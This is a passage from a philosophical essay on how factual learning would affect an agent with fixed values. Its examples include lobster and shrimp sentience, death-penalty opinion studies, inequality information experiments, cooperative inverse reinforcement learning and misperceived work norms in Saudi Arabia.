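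None of the ten reports listed by the Animal Sentience Committee is specifically about crustaceans or octopuses. So if legal recognition of sentience has a practical effect on crabs and lobsters, it will have to come mainly through an older rule. Since 2014, slaughter regulations in Wales have made it an offence to cause decapods avoidable pain when killing them. A cook who thinks that lobsters feel no pain would see nothing in this rule against boiling them alive. Once the law recognises that they do feel pain, boiling them alive looks like avoidable suffering, because a trained person can split a lobster's whole body in ten seconds. Lawyers and campaigners made this argument to the Welsh Government in a 2026 letter, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises.

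In England, Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025) had already promised guidance on killing decapods. The guidance would clarify that live boiling is unacceptable, according to the passage quoted in Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare*. A month later, the shellfish industry's trade association, SAGB (2026), noted that the killing rules appeared to apply but that businesses still had no guidance on what this meant in practice. Neve's *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* reports that the Welsh Government then agreed that live boiling was unacceptable and referred to a review of the whole supply chain by a committee of experts. Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, complained in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that restaurants in Wales were still doing it.

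The Animal Welfare Act still doesn't cover octopuses or crabs, although Birch and colleagues recommended in 2021 that it should. The law on animal experiments doesn't cover crabs either. Veit's *Breaking News* (2026) reproduces a letter in which 126 academics and professionals asked ministers to remove these inconsistencies and set up a standing process for reviewing evidence about other animals, such as insects. A government that gave the pain of crabs a small but positive weight would probably behave much like this, but so would one that cared a good deal and moved slowly. The record so far doesn't settle which kind this government is.

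### How likely, how intense and how many

To decide how much to spend on sparing lobsters, an agent needs some idea of how likely they are to suffer and how badly, not just a grade of evidence. The best-known attempt to estimate this is by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often compares ways of helping people and animals. Bob Fischer presented the results in *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (2023).

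An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst it can feel, on a scale where a human's range is 1. Fischer's team gathered evidence on dozens of traits that might go with stronger feelings, applied several models of how those traits relate to intensity, and combined the results. The figures below are already adjusted for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
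|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

According to these ranges, a shrimp may feel nothing, or it may be capable of feelings as strong as a person's. Fischer did not claim that any particular number was right. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about the models, which more observations of shrimp would not necessarily reduce.

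Suppose an agent whose fixed aim is to reduce suffering has enough money for one of two projects. It can buy equipment that lets restaurants kill 100,000 lobsters quickly, or it can pay for pain relief that spares 50 people an hour of agony each. Boiling takes about two minutes to kill a lobster and splitting takes ten seconds, so the equipment would spare each lobster 110 seconds, or about 3,056 hours in total. Say the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that lobsters suffer, and that if they do, their agony is a twentieth as intense as a human's. The expected benefit is 3,056 × 0.5 × 0.05, equivalent to about 76 hours of human agony. That exceeds the 50 hours the pain relief would prevent, so the agent buys the equipment.

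It would choose the people instead if it thought the chance that lobsters suffer was below about 33%, or if it kept the chance at 50% but put the intensity below about a thirtieth. The figures for crayfish, which are close relatives of lobsters, give a benefit of 116 hours at the median, 1,500 at the high estimate and nothing at the low one. (Multiplying those figures by 50% again would count the same doubt twice.)

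Research that narrowed this range could easily change the decision, so this agent would pay for it, unlike one that cared only about human suffering.

The calculation also rests on a moral assumption that research cannot settle, which is that 3,056 hours of faint pain can be added up and weighed against 50 hours of agony. Some believe that no number of mild pains outweighs one terrible one. An agent with that view would help the people even if it were certain that lobsters feel mild pain. Birch himself is wary of deciding such matters by multiplying uncertain numbers. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) he proposes that once there is a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, panels of citizens should discuss which precautions would be proportionate.

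The usual behavioural evidence is much less helpful for AI systems. A language model learns from text in which people describe their pains and pleasures, so it can produce convincing descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues therefore looked at how systems work internally, using 14 indicator properties they derived from several scientific theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. One indicator is therefore a workspace of limited capacity, through which a system's specialised modules must compete to share information.

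They concluded that no system in 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with most of the indicators. Their method assumes that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. If consciousness needs living tissue, as some researchers think, a computer could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. A system could also be conscious without suffering, if none of its experiences felt good or bad, so the indicators cover only part of what an agent that wants to avoid suffering would need to know.

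### People who deny minds to the animals they eat

Evidence does not always correct people's beliefs about animal minds, partly because some beliefs are convenient. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate the mental capacities of animals and how acceptable it was to eat them. The more edible people considered an animal, the less mind they attributed to it. That could mean people avoid eating animals they believe have richer minds, so the researchers also varied the circumstances.

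In one study, meat-eaters rated the minds of a cow and a sheep. They attributed less mind to an animal after reading that it would be killed, butchered and sold in supermarkets than after reading that it would move to another paddock and eat grass. In another study, participants wrote about how meat is produced, expecting to taste either meat or fruit afterwards. Those who expected meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind, and people who lowered their ratings more felt less bad. The samples were modest and the measures were questionnaires, but whether a cow will be slaughtered does not seem to be evidence about its mental capacities.

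In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) found that participants generally regarded intelligence as an important reason to care about an animal. Participants gave a tapir or an invented animal more moral standing when they learned it was intelligent, but learning the same about pigs had no such effect. They could accept that pigs are intelligent and still fail to apply their own principle, without holding any false belief about pigs. More facts about pigs would not correct that error in reasoning.

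Bastian and colleagues explain the denial of animal minds as a way to relieve the discomfort of enjoying meat while disliking harm to beings with minds. This explanation makes sense only if the dislike is real, because people who did not care about animals at all would have no need to play down animals' minds. So people who deny animal minds for this reason probably have some concern for animals that a true belief about those minds could engage.

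An agent that does not eat, has no habits to defend and feels no guilt would lack this motive for self-deception. If it were coherent in the sense of Good's theorem and wanted to avoid suffering, it could look at the evidence on pigs and act on it. But it might still pick up mistaken beliefs from the people whose writing it learned from. Some tests of language models for speciesism (bias in favour of some species over others) suggest that this can happen. Its makers could also have a financial interest in what it concludes about animals or about itself. And if it had the second cook's terminal value, even an accurate view of pigs would give it no reason to spare them.

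### Whether sentience is a matter of fact

We have assumed so far that the question "Can crabs suffer?" has a true answer that somebody might find out. Some philosophers doubt that such questions always have one. If they are right, an agent could know everything about a crab's body and behaviour and the question would still be open.

Peter Carruthers argues in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) that for many animals there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious. He accepts global workspace theory as the best account of human consciousness. On this theory, a state is conscious when its information is broadcast to many systems in the brain, such as those for memory, planning and speech. Carruthers thinks science has nothing further to explain. In his view, people believe otherwise because each of us has a special first-person way of thinking about our own experiences, as "this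 feeling". When we ask whether a crab's state is conscious, we are asking whether it is like *this*. But brains differ from ours by degrees. An animal's brain may make information available to its memory and some of its decisions, but not to anything resembling human planning or speech. Our concept of consciousness doesn't settle how closely this must resemble human broadcasting for the animal's state to count as conscious.

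One can compare this with asking whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Someone who counts every hair will know all there is to know, but may still have to decide how little hair counts as bald.

The argument relies on a contested theory. On other accounts, consciousness depends on simpler processes in the sensory parts of the brain, which more animals may clearly have. But any theory on which consciousness consists of a physical process that comes in degrees seems to face a similar problem somewhere. A deeper objection, which Jonathan Simon defends in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), is that "conscious" may not be vague in the way "bald" is. We can easily picture a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but it's very hard to picture an experience that is neither there nor absent, since even the faintest pain is a pain. Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Borderline Consciousness* (2023)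 that our failure to imagine a borderline case is weak evidence against one. We would check whether we had succeeded by looking for a definite experience to remember or picture, and a borderline case would not supply one.

Illusionists go further than Carruthers. Keith Frankish argues in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) that experiences lack the private, indescribable qualities they seem to have, and that introspection misrepresents what the brain is doing. On this view a person in pain really is in a bad state. She tries to escape it, cannot think about anything else and remembers it with dread, but the state has no separate painful quality. Critics such as David Chalmers find this unbelievable because the feeling of pain seems more certain than any theory that denies it. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts a strong impression of such a quality.

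In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), François Kammerer points out that illusionism creates a difficulty for ethics. Many people think pain is bad because of how it feels. If illusionism is right and there is no such feel, they need another reason. One possible reply is that the distress, the wish to escape and the damage to everything else the creature wants are enough to make pain bad without it. Carruthers answers his own puzzle similarly. He thinks moral concern can rest on what animals want and on their aversion to injury, whether or not there is any fact about their consciousness.

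If Carruthers or the illusionists are right, much depends on what an agent's fixed value refers to. Suppose two agents both want to avoid suffering and know everything about shrimps. They agree that an injured shrimp tends its wound, gives up food to avoid further damage and has little that resembles human broadcasting. One agent counts any state that an animal strives to end as suffering, so it protects shrimps. The other counts only states that closely resemble human pain, so it doesn't. They disagree about no facts, so learning cannot make either adopt the other's meaning. Designers who wrote only "avoid suffering", without having thought about shrimps, might not know which agent they had wanted.

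Suppose instead that consciousness is real and every shrimp either has it or lacks it. Even a superintelligence might be unable to find out which, because shrimps cannot report their experiences as people can. It could probably improve on present theories by testing them against people's reports, and then apply the best one to other animals. But if two theories fitted all the human evidence and implied different answers about shrimps, it might be left with a probability of, say, 30% that shrimps are conscious, which no further study could change. Its values would then have to determine how to treat a being that might be suffering. An agent that maximises expected welfare would multiply the shrimps' possible suffering by 0.3, while a more cautious one might refuse to risk torturing billions of animals for a small gain.

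How much the answer still depends on values varies with the being. Almost everyone now accepts that newborn babies feel pain, and few scientists doubt that pigs do, since their brains and behaviour resemble ours in many relevant ways. The less a being resembles humans, the less certain the facts are and the vaguer the concept of suffering becomes. Both problems are greatest for insects and machines. Farms already raise about a trillion insects a year, according to one estimate from Rethink Priorities.

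## Learning what causes harm and benefit

In most public arguments, everyone accepts that the people affected can suffer, and the factual dispute is about what will hurt or help them. Suppose a town councillor has to vote on a needle exchange, which gives clean syringes to people who inject drugs. She wants fewer infections and fewer people injecting, and she thinks one new injector is as bad as one infection. She believes the exchange would prevent ten infections a year but draw twenty people into injecting. By her values that is a net harm of ten, so she would vote against it. If she learns that it would draw nobody in, the same values give a net benefit of ten, and she votes for it.

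Correcting a false belief can also leave her vote unchanged. If research lowered her estimate from twenty new injectors to twelve, she would be better informed but still opposed, by a margin of two. Or she might learn that the exchange attracts no new injectors but still oppose it because she wrongly believes that the council would never deliver the syringes. Her verdict depends on a chain of beliefs connecting the policy to the things she cares about, and one false belief in that chain can prevent a correction elsewhere in it from changing her vote.

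### Witches and mousetraps

The best-known example of a shared principle with a false premise comes from C. S. Lewis's *Right and Wrong as a Clue to the Meaning of the Universe*. Lewis believed that all societies share the same basic morality. A man objected that the English had been putting witches to death three hundred years earlier. Lewis replied that they stopped because they no longer believed in witches. If we thought that some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using the powers he gave them to kill people or drive them mad, he argued, surely we would all agree that they deserved to die. He wrote that giving up the belief may have been a great advance in knowledge but was not a moral advance, just as a man is not humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he stopped because he believed there were no mice in the house.

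"All" is too strong, since someone who opposes every execution would want the witches locked up instead. But for the people Lewis has in mind, the moral principle stays the same and only the factual belief changes. An agent with fixed values can improve in the same way. Learning that witches do not exist would not make it kinder, but it would spare the women it would otherwise have burned. The improvement is only as secure as the belief. Lewis's man will set his mousetraps again as soon as he believes there are mice in the house, and a judge who still thinks that people who secretly poison their community deserve death could condemn innocent people again if he wrongly believed this of another group.

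Correcting a factual error can stop witch executions even if people still believe in witches. In 1610 the Spanish Inquisition condemned a group of people for witchcraft at Logroño, and six of them burned. Gustav Henningsen's *The Witches' Advocate* (1980) describes how one of the three judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, then travelled through the region and questioned about 1,800 people, most of them children who had confessed to attending witches' gatherings. He checked their stories against each other and against physical evidence, and reported that he had not found proof of a single act of witchcraft. In 1614 the Inquisition's governing council issued rules that almost ended such executions in its territory. Salazar had learned that the confessions were worthless as evidence, and he could accept this without giving up his belief in the devil or the view that real witches should be punished.

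It is hard to say how much moral change has happened this way. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue in *A Better Ape* (2022) that more accurate beliefs about other people, together with a dislike of treating like cases differently, helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the decline of homophobia. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that the historical evidence doesn't establish this, though they don't claim that the corrected beliefs had no effect. To show that better factual beliefs caused better moral ones, a historian would need evidence that both changed in the same individuals, that the factual beliefs changed first, and that nothing else changed both. Education, an open-minded personality or greater economic security could easily make people both better informed and more tolerant. People who already feel more tolerant of a group may also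 seek out its members and so learn more about them.

Experiments avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter decides at random who receives the information.

### Informing people about the death penalty

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as the states were then applying it. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the decision, claimed that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment and that, if fully informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust and unacceptable". Researchers call the second claim the Marshall hypothesis. He also claimed that information would not move people whose support rested mainly on retribution, the idea that murderers deserve to die whether or not executing them does any good. This third claim matters just as much here, because Marshall was guessing that most Americans valued executions as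 a means and that a minority valued them for their own sake.

Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first test, with 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Support for the death penalty fell among people who received information, especially about its practical effects, though perhaps not far enough to leave a majority opposed. Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer then studied 39 undergraduates in Canada. Among those who received information, opposition rose from 33% to about 71%. The sample was so small that about eight students changing their minds could account for the whole effect.

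Reading an essay hardly makes anyone fully informed, so from the late 1980s Robert Bohm and his colleagues used a semester-long university course on the death penalty instead. Their students knew little at the start and tended to support the punishment less by the end, but in later follow-ups many had drifted back towards their original opinions. Marla Sandys found no such drift a year after teaching her own course to a class of 23. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, a 1991 report on one of these tests, found that, as Marshall had predicted, knowledge had little effect on opinion to the extent that support rested on retribution.

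Studies differ on which facts matter. In Bohm's classes, students came to give more weight to racial discrimination, arbitrary sentencing and the danger of executing innocent people, but their views on deterrence changed little. Around the fiftieth anniversary of the *Furman* ruling, 122 students at a small Catholic university in the American Northeast took a similar course, and opposition to the death penalty again rose with knowledge. Deterrence, cost and the race of the victim predicted the change, but innocence did not. That study had no comparison group, and students who sign up for a course on the death penalty may be unusually ready to rethink it.

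It also matters who chooses the facts, because a teacher can inform people and still lead them to a particular view by what she leaves out. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010) therefore stopped assuming that there was one objective set of facts to teach, and examined how slanted information affects both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

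### Two studies of deterrence, and two readers

A famous experiment seems to show that evidence can make people more stubborn. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates. Half supported capital punishment and believed it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions reduce murder and one finding that they do not. Students rated the study that supported their view as better conducted and more convincing. After reading about both studies, supporters said they were more in favour than before, and opponents said they were more against.

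The first of these results can be explained without a motive. Suppose a coherent agent begins 80% confident that executions deter murder. It thinks any given study has a 70% chance of being sound, in which case it reports the truth, and a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case it reports either answer with equal probability. If the agent reads one study on each side, the two cancel out and its confidence stays at 80%. But the studies contradict each other, so they cannot both be sound. The agent now thinks there is a 66% chance that the study supporting its belief is sound and only a 16% chance that the other is. It will therefore look biased to someone who starts from the opposite belief, even if it has no wish to confirm its own. In this simple model, though, it has no reason to become more extreme.

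People probably don't usually become more extreme either. The 1979 result relied on students' own reports of how far their views had moved, and later researchers who measured opinion before and after people saw the evidence have often failed to find the effect. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. People on both sides tended to move in the direction of the evidence they received, and there was no sign of the backlash one would expect from the 1979 result.

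In the 1970s the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States prevented seven or eight murders, and some later estimates were higher. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule used an estimate of about eighteen. They argued that if it was right, a government that refused to execute murderers was letting innocent people die, so someone who cares about human life might be obliged to support executions. But in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the studies could not show whether capital punishment lowered the murder rate, raised it or left it unchanged. Among other faults, the studies left out the effect of the alternative punishments and relied on guesses about how potential murderers perceive their risk of execution.

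So a voter who wants only to prevent murders cannot at present look up whether to support the death penalty. Her verdict could go from one extreme to the other depending on how executions affect the number of murders, which even the best-informed people do not know. A superintelligence might learn more from the same records, but executions are few and murder rates rise and fall for many other reasons, so the records may not contain enough information to settle the question.

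### Inequality, taxes and a presidential candidate

Some facts are much easier to establish, and economists have tested what happens when people learn them. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) surveyed Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 3,741 people completed the main survey. A randomly chosen group first entered their income and saw where they stood in the national distribution and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had benefited everyone equally. They also learned that the estate tax, a tax on property left at death, affected only the largest 0.1% of estates, and saw a chart on which the economy had grown more slowly in periods with low top tax rates.

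| View | Share without the information | Change among those who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 points |
| The government can usually be trusted | 16% | −3 points |

Respondents' preferred tax rate for the richest 1% rose by less than one percentage point, from an average of about 30%, and support for food stamps did not rise significantly. People had become much more worried about inequality but hardly more willing to support action against it, except through one tax. Some of the information was also weaker than it looked. The chart showed only a correlation over a century, and a careful reasoner would have concluded little from it. Kuziemko and colleagues had deliberately chosen material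 they thought would move opinion.

In follow-up experiments, the researchers found two reasons why the worry had done little to change people's views on policy. First, many respondents did not trust the government. When the researchers asked some of them about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, trust fell and so did support for most programmes against poverty, although concern about poverty did not significantly change. The original information had also lowered trust, even as it raised concern. Second, many people had not connected the problem with the policies. An emotional presentation of life at the poverty line made respondents more concerned but had almost no effect on the policies they favoured. When a similar presentation also showed what the minimum wage and food stamps provide to such a family, support for the minimum wage and for most of the programmes increased.

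The estate tax result is the striking one, and a month later the effect was still 58% of its original size among the 145 people who answered again. But a further experiment suggests that the fact about the 0.1% was not the whole cause. Kuziemko and colleagues compared the original slide, which showed a mansion and said that the tax helped to level the playing field, with four dry sentences about who pays it. Only 12% of people who saw neither version could say how many estates the tax affected. The dry version raised that share by 37 points and the original by 32, yet support for a higher estate tax rose by only 11 points with the dry version and by 29 with the original. The remark about the playing field may also count as information, since it makes a claim about what the tax achieves, but the picture of a mansion does not.

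Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, studied how people respond to corrections of a politician they favour. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, they showed people a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime. Some versions added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen a long way since the early 1990s, and some also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing those figures. The study recruited 1,203 people through a polling company and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk. In the polling sample, Trump's supporters rated the change in crime at 4.17 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the largest increase. The rating was 3.31 with the FBI figures and 3.62 with the chairman's denial as well. Supporters who saw the figures therefore accepted a good part of an unwelcome correction, though they rated the FBI's statistics as less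 accurate than did supporters who had not seen the figures. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked people to watch the first presidential debate and, as soon as it ended, corrected Trump's claim about vanishing jobs in Michigan and Ohio. His supporters' beliefs about unemployment there became more accurate, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, supporters who had seen the correction were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but they were as likely as before to intend to vote for him.

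This does not prove that facts do not matter to voters. A person might support a candidate for his views on abortion or trade, in which case one exaggeration about crime is as irrelevant to her vote as a small change in the number of new injectors was to the councillor's. The result would be more troubling if people who backed Trump *because* they thought crime was rising had learned otherwise and still backed him, but the experiment did not test those people separately.

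### What carries over to an agent without motives

Cecilia Wainryb, a developmental psychologist, used a cleaner method in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991). She asked young people to judge an act while supposing different facts about it, such as whether a child learns anything from a spanking. Their moral judgments tended to follow the supposed facts. This method tests how beliefs affect moral judgments without first having to change those beliefs with evidence, so distrust of the source can't affect the result. Its weakness is that people risk nothing by supposing something for an interviewer, and they may be less flexible when they have spanked their own children.

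Together, Wainryb's experiment and the others suggest that people can draw the right conclusion from a fact but often do not. Somebody who accepts a correction and keeps her old view may hold another false belief that affects a later step in her reasoning. She may have failed to connect two ideas, like the respondents who did not connect poverty with food stamps. The fact may bear on only a small part of her decision, she may value the thing for its own sake, or she may find it unpleasant to change her mind.

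An agent that does not reason from motive would avoid only the last of these obstacles. If it were also highly intelligent it would avoid the second, and if it knew enough it would avoid the first. It would presumably also avoid the drift back to old opinions seen after a course on the death penalty, since a machine can store its conclusions. These advantages are a reason to think that the small effects on policy views understate how much the same facts would change the views of a coherent agent with ordinary human values.

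Other effects probably make the response to information look larger than it is. The mansion should not move an agent that responds only to information. People in surveys may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, and more people dropped out of the group shown the material on inequality (20%) than out of the other group (9%). Calculating a response weight would require measuring both what each person ultimately valued and every belief that linked those values to the policy. None of these experiments did that, so we can't use them to estimate what share of human moral error comes from false beliefs about causes.

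In the experiments, retribution comes closest to being a value that learning more facts would not change. This finding still calls for some caution, because people often give "he deserves it" as a reason without ever having had to separate it from the belief that punishment protects them.

### When agreement on means runs out

People who disagree about ultimate values agree on a great deal in practice, and learning about causes seems to make them agree more. Anyone who learns that dirty water spreads cholera will want clean water, whether she cares about happiness, duty or economic growth. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. But they argue that present agreement about goods such as health, wealth and autonomy is a poor guide to the future, because those goods are useful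 for almost any purpose. This agreement therefore may not show that an informed agent will do mostly good things almost whatever it values.

Their example compares two theories of what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, it is pleasure and the absence of pain, and according to the preference-satisfaction theory, it is getting what one wants. Curing malaria is good under both theories because sick people suffer and cannot do what they want, although health is not good for its own sake under either. As technology improves, people can pursue each theory's goal more directly. The hedonist's ideal life may come to resemble constant, unvarying bliss, with fewer and fewer wishes of any kind. Under the preference-satisfaction theory, that life is no better than an ordinary healthy one and may be worse.

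An example with invented numbers shows how the agreement fails. Suppose one AI cares only about pleasure and another only about satisfied preferences, and each runs a country. Each unit of money spent on health care produces one unit of pleasure and one of satisfied preferences, until spending reaches 100 and everyone is healthy. Each unit spent directly on pleasure, perhaps through drugs, produces only a tenth of a unit of pleasure and no satisfied preferences. Spending directly on satisfying preferences is equally inefficient.

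With a budget of 100, both AIs spend everything on health care. Each achieves the other's goal as fully as its own, and nobody watching could tell them apart. Then the budget grows to 10,000 while the technology stays the same. The pleasure AI spends 100 on health care and the remaining 9,900 on pleasure, producing 1,090 units of pleasure and 100 units of satisfied preferences. The other AI could have produced 1,090 units of satisfied preferences, so by its standard the pleasure AI achieved less than a tenth of what was possible.

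If the budget stays at 100 but a discovery makes the direct methods a hundred times better, each unit of money buys ten units of pleasure. The pleasure AI then closes the hospitals, unless bliss requires a healthy body, and produces 1,000 units of pleasure but satisfies no preferences. By the other AI's standard, the pleasure AI's citizens were better off before the discovery.

Learning causes that last change. The AI has to understand in detail how brains produce pleasure before it can produce pleasure with so few resources, and we would expect a superintelligence to acquire that knowledge. At first, correcting its causal beliefs makes it serve nearly everyone better, whichever theory is true. Later, more knowledge of the same sort makes it promote what one theory values at the expense of what the other values. In the regulator model, the response weight did not change, whereas here the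 same fixed values match the right choices closely while the AI's power is limited and badly afterwards.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give two further reasons to distrust present moral agreement. The first is that people have an interest in conforming. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The second is that people have not reflected much so far, and views that are close now may diverge with more reflection, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles.

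The argument is weaker against agents with mixed values. Few people care only about pleasure. Someone who values pleasure, friendship, knowledge and getting what she wants, each with diminishing returns, will keep spending on all of them however rich she becomes, so she has no reason to close the hospitals. Two such people may weight these values differently and still each build a world the other would find good. But anything she doesn't value may come along with health and wealth only for now, and may disappear once she can directly pursue the things she does value.

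Rivals can also bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine most people turning the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, while a minority who want as much total wellbeing as possible take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group could then get close to the best future it can conceive. They think that if people reach a nearly ideal future, it will most likely be through this kind of trade. Trade works only if each side has something the other wants, so a single superintelligence that already controlled everything would have no reason to make a deal.

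## Learning what people want

An AI that cares only about pleasure will eventually come into conflict with everyone who also cares about something else. Designers who don't know which theory of a good life is right could avoid choosing one by giving the AI a fixed goal that refers to something it has to discover, such as "do what people want". This goal is as fixed as a paperclip maximiser's, because nothing the AI learns will stop it from wanting to do what people want. But what it does for them depends on what it learns about them. If it brings a man tea because it wrongly believes he likes tea, it has made a factual error, and it will stop once it finds out. An AI that valued serving tea for its own sake would keep serving it even after learning that he doesn't like it.

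### A machine that has to discover its goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which goals would explain the behaviour. A robot that watches a woman in the morning can infer that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. Its fixed objective should be to get her what she wants, and it should get better at this as it learns what that is.

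The game has two players, a human and a robot, and a reward function that scores whatever happens according to the human's priorities.

1. Chance picks a starting situation and the human's priorities. Both players know how likely each possibility was, but only the human sees which priorities she has.
2. Both players look at the current situation and act at the same time, and each then sees what the other did.
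3. The reward function scores the step by the human's priorities, and both players get the same score.
4. The situation changes, partly because of what they did, and they act again. Each tries to make the total score as high as possible.

Because the robot and the human share a score, the robot has a reason to learn the human's priorities and the human has a reason to teach them, even though neither behavior is programmed in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can forget everything except the current situation and its current belief about the human's priorities without lowering the score the two can achieve.

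A simplified version of their example shows how the robot learns. Suppose the human wants either paperclips or staples, but not both, and the robot starts out thinking each is equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each item of the kind she wants is worth 1 to her, and the other kind is worth nothing. Making 90 of one kind is worth 45 on average, while making 50 of each is worth 50 for certain, so without more information the robot makes 50 of each.

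The robot now watches her make one item by hand, and she makes a paperclip. It assumes that people make the thing they want 80% of the time and the other thing 20% of the time. The probability that she wants paperclips and makes one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that she wants staples but makes a paperclip is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The robot is therefore 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% sure that she wants paperclips. Making 90 paperclips is now worth 72 on average, so the robot does that. If she had made a staple, it would have made 90 staples by the same reasoning.

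Watching her is therefore worth 22 to the robot. By Good's theorem, any coherent agent can expect such a gain by its own standard, but here the gain is also hers. The robot values information exactly as much as it is worth to her, whereas a regulator with a low response weight will not fund a study that would help everyone else.

People can also help the robot by acting differently from how they would alone. Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and can make two items by hand. Alone, she would make two staples. But if the robot initially considers every split of value between the two items equally likely, and assumes she is acting as she would alone, it will now expect a staple to be worth three times as much to her as a paperclip. It will make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes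 that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games, which also let them relax the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human again chose actions to teach the robot what she wanted, and the robot interpreted them that way.

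### Husbands in Riyadh

People also act on their beliefs about what others want. In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job, and few married women work outside the home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied whether husbands were partly responding to disapproval that did not exist.

In October 2017, researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew about half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

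The researchers showed half of the men, chosen at random, how their group had really answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job. The women could phone people from home, or interview them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some first learned that 82% of married men in a national survey of about 1,500 supported women working outside the home.

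| Outcome | Without the information | Change among those who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signs his wife up for the job service | 23% | +9 points |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home | 6% | +10 points |
| Wife has had an interview for one | 1% | +5 points |
| Woman chooses the job in the malls | 18% | +15 points |
| Woman turns up to do it | 15% | +11 points |

The whole increase in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. The results for wives come from their husbands' answers, and the phone survey lost about a quarter of the men and was too small to show whether more wives actually had jobs.

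Most of the husbands probably did not change their opinion of working women, since they already approved. Bursztyn and colleagues think the men had feared disapproval and learned there was less of it than they thought. Sign-ups rose by a similar amount among the 65 men who had opposed women working outside the home, but so small a group is weak evidence. Those men may also have changed their behaviour without changing their minds.

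Anyone who thinks women should be free to work will count this as a moral improvement, and it came from learning a non-moral fact. But the husbands' wish to fit in would have done harm if the other husbands had turned out to oppose women working. The husbands also learned only what other husbands thought, not what their wives wanted. An agent that aims to do what people want must first decide whose wants count, and surveys cannot settle that.

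Learning what people think about one question also does not settle what they think about another. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports on a survey of students at King Saud University. Both men and women underestimated support for women's employment, as in Riyadh, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

### What Lonnie would want if he knew

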